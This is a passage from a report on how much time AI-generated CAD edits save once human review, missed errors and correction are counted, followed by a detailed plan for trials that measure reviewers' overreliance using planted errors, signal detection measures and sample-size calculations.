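Regenerating can be much slower than any of these repairs. GPT-6 Astra took about 8 minutes on average to rebuild a simple part as a parametric model and 50 minutes for a complex one, according to Zou and colleagues. Those jobs were bigger than moving a hole. The designer can do something else in the meantime, but after waiting 50 minutes to see whether a correction worked, they will have to remind themselves what they were doing.

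### Adding up the whole job

To compare an AI edit with manual work, the calculation has to include errors that the reviewer misses:

average time per edit = request + review + p·d·c + p·(1 − d)·L

Here p is the chance that the edit is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer notices the error, c is the time it takes to correct it, and L is the time lost later if the reviewer misses it. All times are in minutes.

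In this invented example, a request takes 1 minute and a review takes 2 minutes. The AI gets 40% of edits wrong (p = 0.4). Correcting a wrong edit takes 6 minutes, and an error that the review misses adds 60 minutes of work later. Doing the edit by hand takes 10 minutes and never introduces an error.

| Minutes per edit (invented example) | Reviewer catches 70% | Reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
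| Request | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Review | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Corrections | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Escaped errors | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| **Total** | **11.9** | **7.6** |

Using the AI adds almost 2 minutes per edit with the less careful reviewer and saves more than 2 with the careful one. It neither adds nor saves time when the reviewer catches about 79% of wrong edits. If the reviewer caught 39%, the share of silent defects that people fixed in the programming study described earlier, each edit would take 18.6 minutes.

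Faster review can therefore increase the total time. Suppose a new display cuts the review from 2 minutes to 1, but the reviewer catches 80% of wrong edits instead of 90%. The total rises from 7.6 to 8.7 minutes. In this example, the faster review saves time overall only if the detection rate falls by less than about 5 percentage points.

Faster correction saves less time here than better detection. Halving the correction time from 6 minutes to 3 saves the careful reviewer about 1 minute per edit, while raising the detection rate from 70% to 90% saves more than 4. Previews that reduce the number of conversation rounds, as in DisambVR, mainly shorten the request, which takes only a minute here. The new interface for reviewing web agents would save time, since people spotted errors faster without accepting more wrong answers.

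Assuming that manual work is perfect favours doing the edit by hand. If one manual edit in 20 contained an escaped error, manual work would take 13 minutes on average, and using the AI would take the same time at 65% detection. But the formula also favours the AI, because it leaves out the time wasted when a reviewer rejects a correct edit and assumes that every correction works.

Real CAD edits can also take much less than 10 minutes. In the study by Perrett and colleagues, requests took an average of 36 seconds and experts made the edits by hand in about 4.4 minutes, faster than any of the three AI systems. With those two times in place of the invented ones, and corrections also taking 4.4 minutes, the reviewer has to catch 99.8% of wrong edits for the AI to break even. This again treats the manual edits as perfect, although raters rejected some of them. Even so, an AI can save little time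 on a four-minute edit if someone has to spend two minutes checking it.

### Counting the errors as well as the minutes

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, October 2026) makes a similar argument about AI-assisted work in general. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors. This saved him 44 seconds, but he then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

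Lijo contrasts a "stopwatch view" of time saved, which stops when the worker hands over the result, with a "ledger view", which also counts the errors in that result. In the invented example, the reviewer who catches 70% of wrong edits takes 4.7 minutes on average to hand over the part and the one who catches 90% takes 5.2, so the less careful reviewer looks better under the stopwatch view.

The later cost of an error is often unknown, so Lijo suggests reporting how high it would have to be for the tool to stop saving time:

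break-even error cost = minutes saved before handover ÷ extra escaped errors per task

The break-even repair time is 5.3 ÷ 0.12, or about 44 minutes, for the less careful reviewer and about 120 minutes for the careful one. If a bad hole takes an hour to fix, only the careful reviewer saves time.

Lijo applies this to a published experiment with consultants, in which the researchers chose a task because the AI handled it badly. Without AI, consultants took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% got the right answer. With GPT-4 and some training in using it, they took 26.2 minutes and 60% got the right answer. The AI saved time only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

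The paper also asks how long a sensible reviewer should keep checking. It assumes that each extra minute catches the same proportion of the errors still unnoticed:

chance of catching an error = 1 − e^(−review time ÷ κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. If 2 minutes of review catches 70% of wrong edits, κ is about 1.7 minutes. With the other invented figures unchanged, the best review then lasts 4.3 minutes. It catches 92% of wrong edits and brings the total down from 11.9 minutes to 9.3. If a better AI halves the error rate to 20%, the best review falls to 3.1 minutes, but about 3% of all edits still end up as escaped errors. The reviewer uses the better AI to save time, not to let fewer errors through. This result depends on the assumed formula and on reviewers knowing the error rate, and nobody has tested it on people.

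Trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. In one of Lijo's examples, a worker who underestimates the AI's error rate by a factor of ten saves about 12 minutes of working time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, while a worker who overestimates it by a factor of ten loses 7 minutes.

Lijo's experiment used AI reviewers, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs with nine figures each, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors because it checked fewer figures. The prompt stated the cost of each check and each error, which designers rarely know, so the result at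 most hints at how they would behave.

### Slower review and cheaper reversal

Spending longer on review can be a good sign. In *Semantic Commit*, Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 12 people add new facts to a 30-item document, such as the plan for a video game, and change anything that conflicted with the new facts. Their tool highlighted possible conflicts for people to deal with individually. For comparison, people also used ChatGPT Canvas, which tended to make changes across the whole document at once.

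| Average per task | Semantic Commit | ChatGPT Canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 min 41 s | 4 min 7 s |
| Edits people triggered one at a time | 4.0 | 0.65 |

People took significantly longer with Semantic Commit than with Canvas but did not report a significantly higher workload. Semantic Commit let them reject a single change immediately, whereas with Canvas they might have to restore the whole previous version. Canvas failed to find any conflict in 18 cases, and in nine of those the person accepted the result without checking further.

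The extra 94 seconds may have been worthwhile, but the study didn't score the finished documents for errors. At the invented costs above, the extra review would be justified if it raised detection by about 7 percentage points. Five people also skipped parts of the document that the tool hadn't flagged, which is a familiar drawback of highlighting.

Half the participants always looked for conflicts before letting the AI change anything. A CAD program could offer the same option. For example, before moving a hole, the AI could list a bracket that may also need to change, so the designer could correct the plan before any geometry changes.

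*From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight people who edit images for work or as a hobby. They didn't expect the AI to be right every time, but they wanted to compare the image before and after an edit and to undo failures easily. One described the routine as "revert, save intermediate steps, and regenerate".

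Amin and colleagues then built an editor that turns a request such as "more dramatic" into sliders with suggested values. Twelve experienced users preferred these sliders to setting up their own controls, and they adjusted many of the values. But they felt less in control, partly because they couldn't tell why the AI had chosen those sliders. A CAD version would need to label each suggested value with its purpose, for example "10 mm: leaves 5 mm of metal beside the hole".

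Undo is also simpler for an image, which is usually a single file. An edit to the plate may have changed the bracket and a workshop drawing as well, and restoring only the plate would leave it inconsistent with the other two. The AI should save all the affected files together before it starts, so that one click restores them all.

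## Testing whether a review interface works

In the invented example above, an AI editor saves time only if reviewers catch at least 79% of its wrong edits. Most companies probably don't know what share their engineers catch, or whether a diff or a list of checks would raise it. To find out, a design team can give engineers a batch of AI edits that includes known mistakes and count how many mistakes they miss.

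No published trial seems to have tested review interfaces for parametric models with enough people to compare one aid with another. The plan below therefore draws on tests of medical software and programming tools. Most of the evidence on how such trials go wrong also comes from fields other than design.

### Choosing the edits

The team should start with real edits the AI made to the company's own parts. Two or three engineers who won't take part in the trial then decide which edits are right. The US medical regulator, the FDA, also recommends separating the judges from the participants in its 2022 guidance on testing software that marks suspicious spots on medical scans. If the judges can't agree on an edit, the request was probably ambiguous. The team can leave that edit out of the main count, although this makes the trial a little easier than real work.

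Planting errors is quicker than waiting for the AI to make them. For *CADReview* (2025), a project on automatic error detection, researchers altered CAD programs by hand to produce eight types of error, such as a wrong shape or position. But planted errors may not resemble natural ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) describes how software engineers used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remained in a program. The method worked for errors that were easy to find but failed for difficult ones. A trial that relies on planted errors could therefore make reviewers look better than they are.

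The errors should also vary in how visible they are. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) has a useful template. Its experiment put nine defects into each of 47 software design documents. Three were visible in the document, three were missing decisions, and three conflicted with requirements that came up only in an earlier conversation. For the plate, the equivalents might be:

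| Where the error shows | Example |
|---|---|
| In the shape | The hole moved towards the wrong edge |
| Only in the stored model | Fixed coordinates replaced the 12 mm dimension |
| Only outside the part | The bracket hole didn't move |

The team should report results for each type of error separately, because a geometric diff might help with the first and not the other two. In the two experiments in *Don't worry, be active*, people looked for errors in a 3D design project, and the advantage of actively exploring the model over passively watching depended partly on the type of error. Reviewers also need a fair chance of finding each error. If they can't open the bracket file, the test can't show whether they would have noticed the bracket hole.

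### Choosing the people and the groups

The participants should be working engineers who know the kind of part being reviewed. ENR's *CII Study Finds Virtual Reality Helps Reduce Design Errors* describes a study in which construction workers with less than three years' experience spotted twice as many design errors in virtual reality as on a desktop screen. More experienced people improved less. If a review interface for AI edits also helps less experienced people more, a trial with students will exaggerate how much it helps senior staff.

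The team then assigns people to groups at random and gives every group the same requests:

| Group | What people get | What the group shows |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | The request and the original model | Whether the AI is worth using |
| AI only | The edited model in ordinary CAD software | The baseline for every aid |
| AI and diff | The same, plus a design diff | The effect of the diff |
| AI and checks | The same, plus a list of test results | The effect of the checks |
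| AI and explanation | The same, plus the AI's reasons | The effect of the explanation |

People working by hand have no AI edits to accept or reject, so the team compares them with the other participants on total time and on errors left in the finished designs. Adding one aid at a time is slower than testing a complete new interface, but it shows which aids helped. The InstructMesh study could not show whether the preview helped, because every participant had it.

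The condition without AI may be the hardest to fill. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in a study of 57 software developers. The developers proposed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers declined to join, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR concluded that its data understated the benefit.

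Assigning fixed requests keeps people from choosing their tasks, but they can still refuse to take part or quit. The team should therefore recruit only engineers who agree beforehand to join either kind of group, keep sessions short, and report how many people left each group.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose a batch contains 80 correct edits and 20 wrong ones. With the AI only, reviewers accept 70% of each kind. With a new aid, they accept 85% of each kind.

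| | AI only | AI and aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right edits accepted (out of 80) | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong edits accepted (out of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 62 | 71 |

Accuracy rises from 62% to 71%, but reviewers are no better at telling right edits from wrong ones. They accept more of both, including three more wrong edits, and accuracy rises because most of the edits are right. A reviewer who accepted all 100 edits without looking at them would score 80%.

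A reviewer who accepted 85% of the right edits and 40% of the wrong ones would also score 80%, but would let through only 8 errors instead of 20. The trial needs measures that tell these two people apart:

- overreliance, which rises from 70% to 85% in the table;
- underreliance, which falls from 30% to 15%;
- the acceptance gap, which is the share of right edits accepted minus the share of wrong edits accepted, and is zero in both columns;
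- confidence on missed errors, which is the average confidence people report when they accept a wrong edit.

The last measure matters because someone who feels sure about a bad edit is unlikely to look at it again. In the 12-person study of web agents, the new interface seemed to make people more confident in wrong answers without changing how many they accepted.

The acceptance gap has a weakness of its own. It can shrink when people become more lenient, even if they can tell right from wrong as well as before. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two:

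sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here H is the share of right edits accepted and F is the share of wrong edits accepted. Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If one reviewer accepts 69% of right edits and 31% of wrong ones, the gap is 38 points. If a second reviewer accepts 93% of right edits and 69% of wrong ones, the gap is only 24 points. Both have a d′ of about 1, but c is 0 for the first reviewer and about −1 for the second, who needs much less evidence before accepting an edit.

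In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people in the UK judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, either alone or with various kinds of AI help. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but all three groups that received an AI recommendation needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. A group that could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as people working alone, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation.

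People who knew more about the task did better at it, but their thresholds were no different. The tasks were word puzzles, and a "hit" meant finding a real theme rather than accepting a correct suggestion. Still, if the trial had reported only accuracy, the AI would have appeared to have no effect.

### What researchers usually measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, April 2026) reviews experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times. Of 729 search results going back to 2018, only 22 studies qualified.

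| Feature | Studies (out of 22) |
|---|---|
| Used lay people or crowd workers | 20 |
| Reported the accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Reported overreliance | 13 |
| Reported underreliance | 8 |
| Used a simulated AI | 7 |

The studies had 309 participants on average, so many were large enough. Participants' expertise is a bigger problem for a design team, since about half of the studies acknowledged that their participants were lay people or that the task didn't match what participants knew. The wider field probably does worse on measurement than these figures suggest, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that reported only accuracy or how often people agreed with the AI.

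Ten of the studies counted how often people who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one, and nine counted how often people who started with a right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly counts acceptance only where the person and the AI first disagreed. These measures have the advantage of separating people whom the AI persuaded from people who would have given the same answer anyway.

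These measures fit CAD review poorly because an engineer would have to make every edit by hand before seeing the AI's version. They also leave out cases where the engineer would have made the same mistake as the AI, even though that mistake still ends up in the part. For a design team, overreliance across all wrong edits is the better main measure.

### Predicting the AI is a different task

Researchers sometimes test an explanation by asking people to predict what the AI will decide. This is a proxy task, a convenient substitute for the job people will really do. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca et al., 2020) compares a proxy task with the real task.

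The task was to decide from a photo whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI gave the right answer 75% of the time and supported its answers with either four photos of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content, and predicted the AI's decision. In the real-task experiment, 102 people judged the food themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers with one kind of explanation and then the other.

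| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: AI's decision predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the proxy task, people trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates. In the real task, they trusted it more when it listed ingredients, but they were worse at noticing its mistakes. A team that chose by trust ratings from the real task would have picked the explanation that let more errors through. A team that used trust ratings from the proxy task would have picked the better explanation, though the prediction scores didn't favor either. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

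A proxy task may force people to study the AI's explanation, while people doing the real job can skip it and take the AI's answer. In CAD, asking engineers to predict where the AI will put a hole, or to rate how clear its reasons are, would have the same problem, so the trial has to ask them to accept or reject the edit.

The comparison groups in the real task were small but informative. The 18 people without AI were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The 19 who saw the AI's answers without explanations were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw explanations were right 74% of the time. Explanations helped, but people could have done about as well by copying the AI every time. The group without AI was needed to tell how much of the 74% came from the AI.

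Thinking aloud may also change the result. Buçinca and colleagues had another 11 people think aloud while doing the real task, and 8 preferred the similar plates, as people in the proxy task had. Talking may have made them examine the explanations more carefully, so engineers in a trial should work in silence and answer questions afterwards.

### How many people

Suppose reviewers with the AI only catch 60% of wrong edits, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 75%. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, a guide written for vets, has a suitable formula. With two groups of equal size, it becomes:

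judgements per group = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 gives a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.75, each group needs (0.24 + 0.1875) × 7.84 ÷ 0.0225, or about 149, judgements of wrong edits. The 12-person study of web agents had 24 such judgements per interface.

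If each engineer judges eight wrong edits, 149 judgements would seem to need 19 people. But a careful engineer will tend to catch most of the eight and a careless one will tend to miss most of them, so eight judgements from one person tell the team less than eight from different people. Vets have the same problem with cows from one herd. The correction is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

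where b is the number of wrong edits per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. The group then needs 149 × 1.7 = 253 judgements, or about 32 people. Five groups of that size would need 160 engineers, which is a lot for one company.

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a usual range of 0.00 to 0.20, but that range is for people in the same cluster, and repeated judgements by one engineer could be more alike. If the correlation were 0.2, the trial would need 45 people per group. A small pilot would give a better estimate of the correlation.

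Showing each person more wrong edits reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. With 20 wrong edits each, the requirement falls from 32 people per group to 22, and with ρ at 0.1 no number of edits brings it below 15. Testing three aids against the same baseline also creates three chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by three corrects for this, but raises the requirement from 32 to about 43 people per group. If that is too many, the team should test only one aid, so that each group is large enough. DisambVR had too few participants to show whether its versions led to equally good shapes.

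The study needs a variety of edits as well as a variety of people. If all 32 engineers judge the same eight mistakes, the result may depend on those eight. The team can draw each person's edits from a larger pool. Its analysis should allow for differences between edits as well as between people, as the FDA recommends for studies of medical scans.

If 20% of the edits are wrong, as in the accuracy example, each person has to review 40 edits to see eight wrong ones. At 2 minutes each, that takes 80 minutes. Making half the edits wrong would cut the session to 32 minutes, but people may notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work. The FDA calls this context bias, and in a CAD trial it would probably make overreliance look too low and underreliance too high.

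### Practice, simulated AI and visible targets

People get better with practice, which can make whichever interface they use last look best. In *Evaluating Design Review Efficiency and Cognitive Load*, participants reviewed the same building proposal as 2D drawings, as a 3D model and in virtual reality. Someone may spot a badly placed door in virtual reality partly because they have already seen the drawings. Varying the order spreads this advantage across the interfaces, but people still remember individual errors.

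The FDA's study design for scans would also suit CAD. In the first session, each engineer reviews half the edits with the aid and half without. At least four weeks later, they review the same edits with the two halves swapped. The swap cancels out general improvement between sessions, and the gap gives engineers time to forget most of the edits. Because each engineer is compared with themselves, this design can also need fewer people than one with separate groups.

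Practice can also affect groups differently. In the Benk and Miller study, every group improved between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, but only people who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, significantly lowered their threshold. Feedback also stopped between the two sets, so it is unclear whether practice or the lack of feedback caused the change. Either way, a trial with only a few edits per person might end before overreliance grows.

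A simulated AI lets researchers choose exactly how many errors people see. But the researchers also invent the errors and often the explanations, which can distort the results. If the errors are more obvious than real ones, overreliance will look too low. If the explanations are clearer than the AI's would be, they will seem more useful than a real AI's explanations are.

Using recorded output from a real AI avoids most of these problems. The team runs the AI in advance, saves its edits with the reasons and confidence scores it gave, and shows every participant the same material. A recording can't respond to new requests, so the team also needs a live session to measure correction time.

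Showing reviewers the target, as in DisambVR and InstructMesh, or a reference picture, as in CADReview, makes review too easy. It probably raises the number of errors caught in every group, and it may make previews and geometric diffs look especially effective, since they help people compare shapes. It doesn't help reviewers notice a lost dimension. Engineers in the trial should see only what they would have at work, such as the request, the original part and the parts around it.

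### Testing again after several weeks

A single session shows how people use an interface while it is new. Raees and Papangelis found that research on reliance rarely follows people beyond one session. Evidence on later use is mixed and mostly concerns trust. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study of logistics professionals whose trust in an AI grew over time even though they knew it made mistakes.

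*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed 71 students who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in an 80-minute class and then in a longer project. After the class, 49% said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. Reports of falling trust were more common after the project. Among students whose trust had risen at first, 40% said it had since dropped. But the average rating for "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose slightly over the same period, from 3.08 to 3.15 out of 5. Two trust questions in the same survey can give conflicting results, which is another reason to count accepted errors instead.

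A company could test a review interface by adding known wrong edits to engineers' ordinary work, perhaps two a week for four weeks, for a total of eight per person. The engineers would have to agree to this beforehand without knowing which edits are planted, and the software would have to remove any they miss before the design goes to the workshop. Short tests without the AI at the beginning and end of the four weeks would also show whether the engineers' ability to spot errors had declined.
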